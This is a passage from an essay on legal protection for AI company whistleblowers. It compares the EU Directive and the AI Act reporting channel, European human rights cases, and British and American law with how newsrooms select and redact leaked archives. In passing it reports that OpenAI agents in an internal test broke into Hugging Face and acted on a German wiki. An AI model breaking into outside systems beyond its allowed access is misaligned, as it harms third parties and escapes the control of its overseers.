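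The Directive is much more generous than American law to employees who disclose trade secrets. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity only for confidential reports to officials and lawyers. Under the Directive, even public disclosure of a trade secret is lawful if the employee meets the other conditions and reasonably believes the disclosure is necessary to expose the breach. The employee is also not liable for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime, such as hacking. No contract, including a non-disclosure agreement, can waive these rights.

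If the employer later punishes the employee, the court must presume retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had proper grounds. In California, the employee must first show that the report contributed to the punishment. But member states must also penalize people who knowingly report or publish false information.

### Reports about the AI Act since August 2026

Like many American laws, the Directive has the weakness of covering only breaches of law. The EU's AI Act reduces this problem by turning some dangers into breaches. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect their models from theft and attack. In a guide for insiders, Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that such a model has inadequate cybersecurity.

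*Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) explains that before August 2, 2026, the Directive did not automatically protect people who reported breaches of the AI Act. They had to show that the same facts also fell under product safety, privacy or another area listed in the Directive. Since that date, reporting a breach of the AI Act has been enough to qualify.

On the same day, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, the office can demand documents and access to models, require a company to reduce a risk, and in serious cases restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. California's attorney general has no comparable power over a dangerous model that breaks no state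 law. But the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", and companies generally have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. An employee could well wait three months while the dialogue continues, and a court would then have to decide whether a dialogue counts as appropriate action.

The AI Office opened its own channel for insiders in November 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports in any EU language, with supporting documents, from people who work with providers of general-purpose models or of other AI systems that the office supervises. Officials can ask questions through a secure inbox without learning who the person is. Pingen reports that the office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and gives feedback within three months, or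 six in exceptional cases. The Directive protects people who report to EU bodies on the same conditions as those who report to national authorities, so a person whose report to the AI Office goes unanswered can also qualify for protection when disclosing publicly.

Three staff members receive all reports sent through the EU AI Office's whistleblowing tool, according to *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). AIWI advised on the tool's policies and welcomed it, but cautioned that the office still had to prove it could enforce the rules. AIWI also notes that people outside Europe can use the tool but do not get European protection from retaliation. A researcher in San Francisco who reported only a breach of the AI Act could not rely on California's section 1102.5 either, because that section covers only violations of American rules.

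Employees in Europe also face uncertainty because the Directive works through national laws. Koivula and Koch note that every member state had adopted such a law by July 2025, but that the Commission had found in 2024 that several needed to improve their scope and their protection from retaliation. National laws also differ on when an employee may go public, often allowing it only as a last resort. An employee therefore has to check the law of the country that governs the employment contract and cannot safely rely on Article 15 alone.

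It is also unclear whether the protection covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. This may be the most important gap for AI staff, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal test. The effects outside the company might have brought the break-in under the rules, but an employee who raised the alarm in May could not have pointed to any.

National security is the other limit. The Directive does not affect laws on classified information or member states' power to protect their essential security interests, and the AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. Someone who finds a dangerous flaw in a model built for an army may therefore have no breach to report, and may not be free to describe the flaw.

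### The six criteria of the European Court of Human Rights

Employees in Europe can also rely on the right to freedom of expression in Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU institution, applies the convention in 46 countries, including the United Kingdom. The court decides whether a state has violated the convention, so employees must first take their cases through their national courts.

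The European Court of Human Rights set out its approach to public disclosure in *Guja v. Moldova* (2008). Iacob Guja, who ran the press department of Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office, gave a newspaper two letters. One, from the deputy speaker of parliament, appeared to pressure prosecutors over a case against four police officers. The office dismissed him. The court accepted that an employee should normally go first to a superior or another competent authority, and to the public only as a last resort. It then weighed six factors and ruled for Guja.

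The European Court of Human Rights revisited the factors in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023). Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg, where another employee had already leaked hundreds of favorable tax agreements between multinational companies and the Luxembourg authorities. After seeing a television program about the agreements, Halet gave the journalist behind it 16 more documents, 14 of them tax returns. PwC dismissed him, and a criminal court gave him a suspended prison sentence and a €1,000 fine. An appeal court removed the prison sentence but kept the fine.

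| Criterion | *Guja* | *Halet* |
|---|---|---|
| Channels used | The office had no reporting procedure, and its head had known of the pressure for about six months without responding | The tax practices were lawful and part of PwC's normal business, so PwC had nothing unlawful to put right |
| Authenticity | Both letters were genuine | All the documents were genuine |
| Good faith | No sign of a grudge or hope of gain | No wish to make a profit or harm PwC |
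| Public interest | Political interference with prosecutors, and the government's attitude to police brutality | The tax practices of well-known multinationals |
| Harm | Public confidence in the prosecutors | The reputations of PwC and its clients; theft of data; breach of professional secrecy |
| Penalty | Dismissal, the heaviest available | Dismissal, a criminal conviction and a €1,000 fine |

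Luxembourg's appeal court had applied the same criteria and decided that the harm to PwC outweighed the public interest, because the tax returns added nothing essential or new to the debate. According to CDBF, a Swiss center for banking law, a seven-judge chamber of the European court found no violation of Article 10 in 2021. Halet asked the court to refer the case to its 17-judge Grand Chamber, which ruled in his favor in February 2023 by 12 votes to 5.

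The Grand Chamber held that a public debate can continue for years and that later information can still contribute to it. Any taxpayer can understand a tax return, while few people understand a complex tax agreement. The Grand Chamber also held that courts must now count all the harm a disclosure causes, including harm to clients and to professional secrecy, not just harm to the employer. The Luxembourg court had not done this, so the Grand Chamber weighed the interests itself and found that the public interest outweighed the harm.

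*Halet* matters for AI because the practices disclosed in that case were legal. The Grand Chamber said that a disclosure can be justified if it reveals unlawful acts, lawful but reprehensible conduct, or only information that feeds a public controversy, with the public interest weakening in that order. It also accepted going straight to the media when the problem is an employer's normal, lawful business. A researcher in Paris who revealed a company's lawful plan to release a dangerous model soon might therefore have a defense under Article 10, even if there was no breach under the Directive. The defense would be far from certain to succeed. Halet's documents described past tax arrangements, whereas details of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker, and a court would have to count that as harm.

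### Public disclosure in British and American law

The Directive does not bind the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, but British law has protected some public disclosures for more than 25 years. The *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998* added protections to an existing employment law. According to a UK Government summary, they cover reports of crimes, breaches of legal duties, and danger to anyone's health or safety. The danger does not have to break a law or reach a particular death toll.

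A worker will usually report to the employer, a lawyer or a "prescribed person", meaning a regulator or other official on a government list. To disclose more widely, the worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must be acting reasonably in all the circumstances. The worker must also meet at least one of three conditions: they have already told the employer or a prescribed person, they reasonably fear retaliation from the employer, or there is no prescribed person to tell and they reasonably fear that the employer would hide the evidence.

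The worker can skip these additional conditions if the failure is "of an exceptionally serious nature". Even then, the amended *Employment Rights Act 1996* requires employment tribunals to consider who received the information. Giving the relevant facts to a security reporter would probably be easier to justify than posting an entire incident file online. In 2013 Parliament removed the good faith requirement, so a worker with a grudge can now win, although a tribunal may reduce the compensation by up to a quarter.

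The best-known US case about a protected disclosure to the press is the Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015). In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) warned its air marshals, the armed officers who protect passenger flights, that terrorists were planning to hijack planes. A few days later it canceled all overnight missions from Las Vegas. Robert MacLean, a marshal based there, asked a supervisor why and learned that the agency wanted to save money on hotels. He called the department's inspector general, whose office said nothing could be done, and then told an MSNBC reporter about the cancellations. Members of Congress criticized the decision, and the TSA reversed it within 24 hours of the story. The agency fired MacLean in 2006, after he had admitted being the source.

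The Whistleblower Protection Act protects "any disclosure" that a federal employee reasonably believes to show a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It does not list permitted recipients, so a reporter can be one. It excepts disclosures "specifically prohibited by law" and information that an executive order requires to be kept secret for national defense or foreign affairs. The TSA's regulations prohibited MacLean's disclosure, but the Supreme Court held 7 to 2 that a regulation was not a "law" in this sense (SCOTUSblog, *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean*). Otherwise any agency could escape the act by writing a rule against whistleblowing. The ruling decided only whether the exception applied, since the appeals court had already sent the case back for a decision on whether the disclosure met the act's other requirements.

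*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), AIWI's guide to good legislation, acknowledges that international best practice protects public disclosure in cases of grave danger or persistent inaction. It nevertheless advises American legislators against this protection on grounds of feasibility, because it is "unprecedented in the US".

That is not true of American law in general. The Whistleblower Protection Act is a federal precedent, and in some ways it goes further than the Directive, since it sets no deadlines and does not require an employee to try another channel first. The private sector has some precedent too. In *Donovan v. R.D. Andersen Construction* (1982), a federal court in Kansas held that workplace safety law protected an employee who had spoken to a newspaper. In *Guja*, Moldova's government argued that 21 American states did not protect disclosures to the media, which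 suggests that some of the others did.

The claim is much closer to the truth for AI companies. The Whistleblower Protection Act does not cover their staff, and neither California's two statutes nor the main bill in Congress protects disclosures to the press. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not protect two Boeing auditors who had talked to a newspaper. Ganz and Koch may still be right that a bill would fail if it protected public disclosure, given that California's legislators would not even keep coverage of contractors in SB 53. But this is a political judgment, and a legislator who disagrees can copy existing federal wording.

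### State secrets and the public-interest defense

The secrets of AI companies are mostly commercial, but staff on defense projects may also handle classified information. If they disclose it, they risk going to prison as well as losing their jobs. Supporters of conditional disclosure want them to have a public-interest defense, which would let them argue in court that the public benefit outweighed the harm.

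The fullest model is the Tshwane Principles, which 22 organizations and academic centers published in 2013 after consulting experts from more than 70 countries. The principles have no legal force, but they would protect an official who publicly reveals serious wrongdoing if internal channels have failed or do not exist, if using them would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence, or if life, health or the environment is in serious and imminent danger. The official must disclose only what is reasonably necessary and must reasonably believe that the benefit outweighs the harm. Under the principles, even an official who fails these tests should be able to raise a public-interest defense at trial.

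Canada has had a statutory defense since 2001, though a much narrower one. It applies to people permanently bound to secrecy by law, such as intelligence officers. They must have acted to reveal a crime that they reasonably believed someone had committed, was committing or was about to commit while carrying out government duties, so revealing a grave danger that involved no crime would not qualify. Unless disclosure was necessary to prevent death or serious injury, they must first have told a senior official and then an independent review body, and waited a reasonable time for each to respond. The court weighs the public interest only if these conditions are met, considering factors such as the seriousness of the crime, the harm, and whether the person disclosed more than necessary.

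The United Kingdom has no such defense. David Shayler, a former officer of the security service MI5, gave documents to a newspaper in 1997. In *R v Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that the Official Secrets Act 1989 did not allow a defendant like Shayler to argue that a disclosure was in the public interest. It found this compatible with Article 10 because Shayler could have gone to the police, prosecutors or ministers, or asked for permission to publish and challenged a refusal in court. The 1998 act does not change this, because it does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime. In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended a public-interest defense and an independent commissioner to investigate concerns. Parliament passed the National Security Act in 2023 without adding the defense to the 1989 act.

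The European Court of Human Rights has been more sympathetic to public disclosure when official channels were useless. The court's *Whistleblowers and freedom to impart and to receive information* (2024) summarizes the case of Bucur, a Romanian intelligence officer who held a press conference to release his agency's "top secret" recordings of phone calls by journalists and politicians. The court ruled in 2013 that his conviction violated Article 10. The agency had no official reporting procedure, his superiors were themselves implicated, and he had first approached a member of the parliamentary commission that supervised the agency.

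American law gives very little protection to a defendant who disclosed national defense information in the public interest. The Espionage Act of 1917 makes it a crime to willfully give such information to someone not entitled to receive it. The Act has no public-interest defense, and courts have generally refused to let defendants argue that the public benefited.

Daniel Ellsberg stood trial for leaking the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of American decisions in Vietnam, which showed that successive governments had misled the public about the war. He had contributed to the history as an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that worked for the department. He copied it in 1969 and offered it to several members of Congress, including Senators William Fulbright and George McGovern, but none of them made it public. He then gave most of it to *The New York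 Times*, which began publishing it in June 1971. He held back four volumes on diplomatic negotiations because he feared that releasing them would disrupt the talks.

Prosecutors charged Ellsberg with espionage, theft and conspiracy, which together carried up to 115 years in prison. By his account, when his lawyer asked him in court why he had copied the papers, the prosecution objected and the judge would not let him answer. In May 1973, before the jury reached a verdict, the judge dismissed all the charges because of government misconduct, including a burglary of the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist by men working for the White House. The dismissal did not establish any right to do what Ellsberg had done. Edward Snowden, whom prosecutors charged under the Espionage Act in 2013, would face the same obstacle to explaining his motives to a jury.

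Ellsberg would have had a good case under the Tshwane Principles because he tried Congress first and withheld the most sensitive volumes. Canada's defense would have been harder to use, because misleading the public about a war is not necessarily a crime. The Whistleblower Protection Act would not have helped him even if it had existed, because he worked for a contractor and the papers were classified.

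### Can insiders predict what a court will decide?

Critics object that conditional protection leaves employees to guess how judges will weigh harms and benefits. In *Halet*, four of the five dissenting judges wrote that almost anything could count as information that sparks a public debate, even a leader's health or a politician's bank balance. They complained that the ruling "leaves both sides facing difficult choices with uncertain outcomes". By contrast, *New Wine in Old Bottles* (2023), published on the constitutional law website *Verfassungsblog*, argued that the judgment still fell short for whistleblowers.

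The history of the case supports the dissenters on this point. The Grand Chamber considered the same 16 documents as the Luxembourg appeal court and the first European chamber, and reached the opposite conclusion. The final ruling came more than ten years after Halet's disclosure. Meanwhile, a settlement allowed PwC to register a €10 million mortgage over Halet's assets. The Supreme Court decided MacLean's case almost nine years after he was fired. The prospect of winning after a decade would give an AI researcher little reassurance.

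Reporting to an official does not always protect a worker either. In one case summarized by the European court, a French electricity worker warned a senior local official about the dilapidated network and the risks to public safety. The court rejected the worker's complaint about being dismissed, because the warning was exaggerated and included personal remarks.

Lawmakers can, however, make the tests far more predictable than the court's six criteria. An employee can easily tell when three months have passed. Article 15 of the Directive does not require employees to weigh the public benefit against the harm, and it protects those who are reasonably mistaken about the facts. Employees must still make some judgments, such as whether a danger is imminent or a response appropriate, but they can get advice on these. The *Employment Rights Act 1996* protects what a worker tells a lawyer in the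 course of getting legal advice. It is also hard to see how removing the protection would help, since the outcome of going public would be predictable only because employees would be sure to lose.

This reply addresses the employee's problem better than the public's. In *MacLean*, the government warned that the secrecy of security information would depend on the judgment of each of the TSA's 60,000 employees. The Supreme Court called such concerns legitimate but left Congress and the president to address them. AI companies could raise the same concern about a model's weaknesses. A single employee who misjudged the danger could publish a method of defeating a safeguard, and no later ruling could undo the disclosure.

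The Directive's necessity requirement provides some protection here, because an employee can usually reveal that a safeguard fails without explaining how to defeat it. An American law could make this limit explicit by protecting public statements about the danger and the company's response, while allowing technical details to go only to officials. Employees would find that rule easier to follow than an instruction to balance harms, though the public would sometimes have to trust their account of the danger.

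## The case for journalists who select and redact

Readers do not have to take an employee's word about a danger if a journalist has seen the evidence for it. Supporters of the press want the employee to give that evidence to a newsroom, which can check that it is genuine, judge how much the public needs, and remove whatever would hurt people. The newsroom can then publish even if the company has ignored the warning and no official has the power to act on it.

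Supporters of the press want editors to decide what to publish story by story, with the documents in front of them, rather than have a statute set the tests in advance. Edward Snowden chose this route in 2013 when he leaked files from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. One of the journalists he chose wrote on Common Dreams (2014) that Snowden had asked them to judge carefully what to publish and had played no part in those decisions since.

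A lot therefore depends on what the newsroom does with the documents.

### From the document to the story

Reporters start by doubting the source. Dean Baquet, who edited the Los Angeles Times in 2006, and Bill Keller, who edited The New York Times that year, described their procedure in the Los Angeles Times article *When do we publish a secret?* Their reporters had no security clearances and could not subpoena anyone, and a source might have an agenda or know only part of the story. So the reporters looked for people with other points of view and went back to their sources when the accounts conflicted.

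The most direct way to authenticate a document is to ask the organization that wrote it. The Intercept, a news site that began by reporting on Snowden's files, routinely does this, according to its *First Look to Support Defense of Reality Winner in Espionage Act Prosecution* (2017).

Asking for comment also gives the organization a chance to name a specific harm. Baquet and Keller gave the responsible officials a fair opportunity to comment before publishing anything about a classified program. If the officials said publication would be dangerous, the editors held the story and listened, often off the record so the officials could explain themselves without giving away more secrets.

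The Guardian, a British newspaper, did this on a large scale with Snowden's files. Its editor, Alan Rusbridger, told members of Parliament in December 2013 that the paper had been in contact with officials more than 100 times in six months, according to the transcript in the House of Commons' *Counter-terrorism*. These contacts included the White House, the FBI, the NSA, the British prime minister's office and GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart. Press Gazette reports that the Guardian also consulted the secretary of the DA-Notice committee, which advises British editors on defense secrets, about every Snowden story except one, which Rusbridger said was politically embarrassing but did not threaten national security.

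Officials may have little to add if the journalists have been careful. Common Dreams' *An Insiders' NSA* (2016) reproduces The Intercept's account of preparing a batch of the NSA's internal newsletters. The Intercept's staff examined each document and removed the names of junior employees, along with anything else that could seriously harm innocent people. The NSA's comments then led to only two more redactions, both of names.

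Preparing leaked documents for publication involves more than redacting them. The Intercept's *Snowden Archive* lists evaluation, legal review, research, reporting and redaction as steps before publication. The newsletters had come from an internal NSA website, and The Intercept's *How We Prepared the NSA's Sensitive Internal Reports for Release* (2016) explains that staff first had to build a secure system to handle them and convert them into clean documents.

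Editors also cut operational detail. Baquet and Keller removed details that added little to public understanding but might help the targets of surveillance. The Washington Post agreed not to name the countries that hosted secret CIA prisons, but readers could still judge whether the United States should have such prisons. Editors who spoke to American Journalism Review said they were willing to leave out technical details that could endanger lives.

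The public usually sees only extracts. Rusbridger said the Guardian had received 58,000 files and in six months had published 26 documents and a few redacted pages from others. Those 26 documents are less than 0.05 percent of the files. BBC News' *Only 1% of Snowden files published* gives a higher figure, presumably because it includes files that the paper reported on without reproducing.

Journalists keep the rest of the archive closed, sometimes even to governments. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), a network that organizes joint investigations, holds the Panama Papers, a huge leak about offshore companies. It refuses to give the files to any government because it does not consider itself an arm of law enforcement. An AI company's employee who wants a regulator to have the full documents, so that it could investigate further, would have to send it a separate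 copy.

### When officials object

In the United States, editors make the final decision about what to publish. Jill Abramson, who edited The New York Times when the Snowden stories began, recalls in Columbia Journalism Review that she told James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, that any future request to hold a story had to come from President Barack Obama or his national security adviser.

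In September 2013 the Times, the Guardian and ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, were about to report that American and British agencies could defeat much of the encryption used on the internet. Officials asked them not to publish. Poynter's *NYT/Guardian/ProPublica collaboration* reports that the newsrooms removed some facts and published. According to The Intercept's *A Redaction Re-Visited* (2016), the NSA had objected to any reporting on the program because it would tell terrorists that encryption products were compromised. An editor can't use an objection that broad to decide which sentences to cut. In *Why We Published the Decryption Story* (2013), ProPublica's editor, Engelberg, and its president, Tofel, explained the decision to readers.

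More than two years later, The Intercept reconsidered one of the redactions and reported that the NSA had targeted "the two leading encryption chips". Editors have good reason to redact when in doubt, because they can publish withheld details later but cannot take back what they have already published.

Holding back a whole story can do more damage. The New York Times delayed its report on the NSA's warrantless eavesdropping for more than a year, until December 2005. According to WKNO FM (2014), a public radio station, Keller explained that top officials had assured the editors in 2004 that legal checks on the program had satisfied everyone involved. Snowden concluded that he could not rely on the paper's judgment and took his files elsewhere.

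HuffPost reports that Baquet, who later edited the Times, came to think the press had sometimes been "too quick to withhold information at the request of the government". Even a short delay could be decisive when the story is about an AI model. If an editor held a story about a dangerous release for a year, the public would have been using the model for most of that time.

British editors have less freedom to refuse. In July 2013 the government threatened the Guardian with legal action that could have stopped its reporting. The dispute ended with the destruction of hard drives that held some of Snowden's files (Common Dreams, 2013). Guardian staff did this themselves, following GCHQ's instructions, after Rusbridger had told officials that there were copies abroad. He warned Parliament that if it criminalized newspapers, the next leaker would "dump the stuff on the internet".

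### The Snowden, Facebook and Panama archives

The results of this approach can vary widely among large leaks. Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, disclosed internal company documents in 2021. The source of the Panama Papers, who has never been publicly identified, gave the law firm Mossack Fonseca's files to the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, which shared them with ICIJ.

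| | Snowden (2013) | Haugen (2021) | Panama Papers (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the source took | Classified files, of which the Guardian held 58,000 | Thousands of pages of internal documents | More than 11.5 million files |
| Who received them | Several journalists | The SEC, Congress, state attorneys general and the press | Süddeutsche Zeitung, then ICIJ and its partners |
| What newsrooms published | News stories, selected documents and, later, batches of NSA newsletters | News stories and some of the documents | News stories and a searchable database of nearly 214,000 offshore entities |
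| What they withheld | Names of intelligence staff, some technical details and most of the files | Names of users and low-level employees | Emails, passport numbers, bank details and financial transactions |
| What followed | The end of a mass surveillance program, and a ruling that it had been unlawful | A Senate hearing and wide public debate | Resignations, tax investigations and over $1.36 billion recovered |

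Snowden's files had the clearest effect on the law. One of the first stories revealed that the NSA was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. Every day, telephone companies had to hand over the numbers, time and length of each call, but not its content. Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act in 2015, and the program officially ended that year (Setzer, 2020, *NSA Bulk Phone Data Collection Unlawful, Appeals Court Rules*).

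The courts took longer. In February 2013, a jury in California convicted Basaaly Moalin and three other Somali immigrants of sending money to a terrorist group. The defendants learned about the phone records program only months later, from Snowden's disclosures. Officials then defended the program by saying it had helped catch Moalin, and the FBI's deputy director told Congress that the bureau could not have reopened the investigation without the NSA's tip.

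The four men asked for a new trial. In *United States v. Moalin*, Judge Berzon (2020) wrote for a federal appeals court that the program had violated the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and might have violated the Constitution. The court still upheld the convictions, because the phone records had not tainted the evidence at trial. It added that any different impression given by officials' statements was inconsistent with the classified record.

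*Moalin* is strong evidence for the press's role. The program had run under secret court orders, and the defendants could not challenge it until they knew it existed. Publication also led officials to make claims about the program's value that judges could compare with the secret files. But the ruling came seven years after the first stories and five years after the program ended.

Haugen's case is closer to that of an AI company employee, because she exposed a private-sector employer and used several routes, including complaints to the SEC and testimony in the Senate. NBC San Diego reports that her lawyers removed the names of users and lower-level employees before giving the documents to Congress. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), a group of 17 American news organizations then reviewed the redacted versions, and each reported on them independently. Fortune (2021) adds that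 some documents also went to the attorneys general of five states, including California. Officials therefore had more complete evidence than the public, and a reader who doubted a news story knew that the SEC had the originals.

The documents showed the public what Facebook's own staff had found. CBS News describes a 2019 experiment in which a Facebook researcher set up a dummy account and followed the platform's suggestions. Within days, the account was showing only conspiracy theories and other extreme or false content. Outsiders could have run the same experiment, but without being able to show that the company already knew the result.

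Haugen's effect is harder to determine. In October 2023 more than 40 states sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, over harm to young users, but they had also investigated the company themselves. The newsrooms also disagreed about how much to release. Gizmodo, a technology news site, promised to publish everything it could as fast as possible. When many newsrooms share an archive, the one most willing to publish largely determines how much of it stays private.

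The Panama Papers show that journalists can publish data on a large scale without releasing the raw files. More than 370 reporters in nearly 80 countries studied the files for a year, according to ICIJ (2016). A month after the first stories, ICIJ published a database that connected offshore companies with the people behind them. For an earlier leak, ICIJ had already adopted the rule of keeping only information that shows who owns a company, according to its *Offshore Leaks Database FAQs* (2013). It kept postal addresses because many people in the database shared names.

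The Panama Papers led Iceland's prime minister to resign over an offshore company he had co-owned with his wife. By July 2022, governments had recovered more than $1.36 billion in taxes, fines and penalties by ICIJ's count, even though ICIJ had refused to give them the files. Much of what the papers exposed was legal, which Obama called the biggest problem. Publicity may likewise be the only way to get legislators to look at dangerous but legal practices at AI companies.

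Selection did not protect everyone who had done nothing wrong. The database, which included data from the earlier leak, named more than 360,000 people and companies. ICIJ acknowledges that there are legitimate reasons to own an offshore company, but someone named in the database may have trouble convincing a neighbor or an employer of that.

### Why the law protects the publisher and not the source

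American law makes it very hard for the government to stop a newspaper from publishing. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Nixon administration tried to block publication of the Pentagon Papers, which Daniel Ellsberg had leaked. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the administration because it had not met the heavy burden of justifying a "prior restraint", an order that forbids publication in advance.

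The ruling did not settle whether prosecutors could charge a newspaper after publication, and some of the justices suggested that they could. Power Line, a conservative blog, cited this against Baquet and Keller, arguing that editors are subject to the criminal laws on defense secrets like anyone else. The Espionage Act contains no exemption for journalists, so the argument has some basis. Prosecutors have usually pursued sources rather than journalists. Rusbridger told Parliament that the US attorney general, Eric Holder, had said that, based on what he had seen so far, he did not intend to prosecute Glenn Greenwald, one of the journalists who received Snowden's files. But a later attorney general could decide differently.

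*Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) covers the publication of information that someone else obtained illegally. An unknown person secretly recorded a phone call between two teachers' union officials during a pay dispute, and Fredrick Vopper, a radio host, played the recording on air. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected the broadcast, even though Vopper had reason to know the recording was illegal. He took no part in making it and obtained it lawfully, and it concerned a public issue.

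A story about an ignored safety warning would fit this reasoning well, but one that printed a model's technical design might not, because the court expressly left open whether the same protection would apply to trade secrets. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that judges could sometimes order a person to stop posting a trade secret online. That case involved code for defeating the copy protection on DVDs, and the California court stressed that the code contributed nothing to public debate. A newsroom that leaves out such material reduces both its legal risk and the danger to others.

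None of this helps the person who supplied the documents. Vopper won partly because he had not made the recording, and whoever made it could not have used that defense. An AI company's employee has usually signed a confidentiality agreement and owes the employer a duty that the reporter does not. California's two whistleblower statutes do not protect disclosures to the press. The newsroom may therefore publish safely while the employee is fired and sued over the same documents.

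Anonymity is often the employee's best protection. California's constitution stops courts from holding journalists in contempt for refusing to name a source. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), a state appeals court applied this protection to websites that had published Apple's plans for an unreleased product, and ruled that Apple could not force them to name the leaker. But the protection does not stop a company from investigating its own staff, and it does not help if the newsroom reveals the source by mistake.

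### Failures of redaction and source protection

In January 2014 The New York Times published an NSA slide that it had not redacted properly. The editors had chosen the right details to hide, but readers could still find the name of an NSA employee and learn that the agency was targeting al-Qaeda in the Iraqi city of Mosul.

Reality Winner suffered for a different kind of mistake. In 2017 Winner, who worked for an NSA contractor, anonymously mailed The Intercept a top-secret report on Russian military hacking of US voting systems. The FBI arrested her two days before The Intercept published its story on June 5. Court documents suggested that investigators got some of their clues from the site's reporting. She was later sentenced to 63 months in prison.

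After an internal review, The Intercept's editor-in-chief, Betsy Reed, admitted that "our practices fell short" at several points and took responsibility. The Intercept (2018) later stressed that the government had several other ways to find Winner, so better practices might not have saved her. In *Open Letter from Laura Poitras*, Poitras, a founder of The Intercept and one of the journalists Snowden had chosen, called the internal review a cover-up because Reed had overseen both the original story and the review. She said the site's parent company fired her for raising such concerns. The Intercept (2020) again acknowledged errors in handling the document.

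The Intercept also said its story had played a crucial role in alerting local election officials who had not known about the hacking. The site had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, since the report was secret and those officials ran the systems it described.

Reporters show documents to the organization concerned to avoid publishing a forgery or causing needless harm, but, as in Winner's case, this also gives the organization evidence about the source. The Intercept says it can't eliminate this risk. The risk may be especially high at an AI company, where only a few people may have seen a particular test result.

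Archives can also spread before anyone has redacted them. Rusbridger conceded that the Guardian had shared Snowden's files with The New York Times without first removing the names of intelligence staff, and he could not say what proportion of the files anyone had read. The two papers had agreed not to use the names, and Rusbridger said that none had leaked from the Guardian. A British government spokesman nonetheless said that publication had damaged national security.

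### Can editors judge technical AI material?

At the same hearing, Ian Austin, a member of Parliament, asked Rusbridger why an editor should be better placed than the heads of the security services to decide what to publish. Rusbridger replied that he did not claim that, but that security was only one part of a broader debate. This is a good answer on whether the public should know about mass surveillance, because citizens are entitled to weigh their privacy against their safety.

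The case for letting journalists select and redact is less convincing when they have to judge whether a particular paragraph is dangerous. Any editor can recognize the name of a spy, but few could tell which line in a record of a model's biology tests would help someone make a weapon, or whether an example of a failed safeguard would teach readers to defeat it. The company's experts could tell, but they have a reason to call everything dangerous.

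Supporters of the press can reply that newsrooms have learned difficult subjects before. In an interview excerpted by Nieman Lab (2013), two ProPublica journalists who worked on the encryption story discussed data mining and the mathematics of cryptography. ICIJ trained its partners to understand the offshore records. Reporters can also catch false claims without being specialists. In *Making Decisions About What to Publish*, Gellman recalls doubting the American commander's briefings during the 1991 Gulf War because the commander's estimate of daily damage to Iraqi tanks had risen tenfold from one week to the next.

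A stronger reply is that journalists seldom need to publish dangerous details to report on a company's conduct. Suppose a reporter had received OpenAI's incident records in early July 2026. The story would have needed the dates of the warnings, the advice that a hacking test could continue, and the names of the leaders responsible, but not the newly discovered flaw in Artifactory. Even an editor who didn't understand the flaw could have seen that readers didn't need it to judge OpenAI's decisions.

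That rule fails when the technical detail is the story. If a company says its model can't help make a weapon and an employee has a test result suggesting it can, the newsroom has to find out whether the test was sound. Many of the people best qualified to judge it are employed by AI companies or test models under agreements with them. Consulting one of them means showing the material to another person, who may have a duty to the company or a stake in the answer.

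Careful checking also takes time. The Guardian talked to the White House for three weeks before publishing one story about Tor, a network for anonymous communication, and the reporters on the Panama Papers spent a year on the files. If an employee expects a dangerous release within days, the model may come out before the newsroom has finished checking the documents.

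## The case for publishing whole archives

An employee who puts a company's whole archive online does not have to wait for a newsroom to finish checking it. Supporters of mass publication see more lasting advantages too, because readers can compare every claim with the original documents and look for things no editor thought important. It also matters less if editors give in to pressure, since everyone has the evidence.

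Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, applied this argument to companies. He told Forbes that a set of internal bank documents would give a "true and representative insight" into how executives behave, and compared the documents to the Enron emails. If a newspaper prints one warning that an AI company ignored, readers can't tell whether it was typical. With the complete incident records, they could count how many warnings the company received and how many it acted on.

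A complete record can also make up for what journalists don't know. Researchers were able to work out what OpenAI's agents had done on the German wiki because they had its whole edit history. A few extracts chosen by a reporter would probably not have been enough. But the wiki was already public, so nobody had to leak that record.

Editors have recently come under pressure to withdraw their reporting. In November 2023 Reuters reported that Appin, an Indian company, had hacked politicians, executives and military officials for paying clients, which Appin denies. A few weeks later Reuters took the story down because of a New Delhi court order, and several other outlets cut or removed their own reports about Appin. *A leak-hosting site looks to thaw the chill of censorship*, a 2024 interview in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes how Distributed Denial of Secrets (DDoSecrets), a nonprofit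 that publishes leaked and hacked data, put the story back online with supporting documents and spread copies through a file-sharing network. Its co-founder, Emma Best, said "we couldn't take it back if we wanted to". This defeats censorship, but it also means that a publisher can't undo a mistake.

### Assange's theory of leaks

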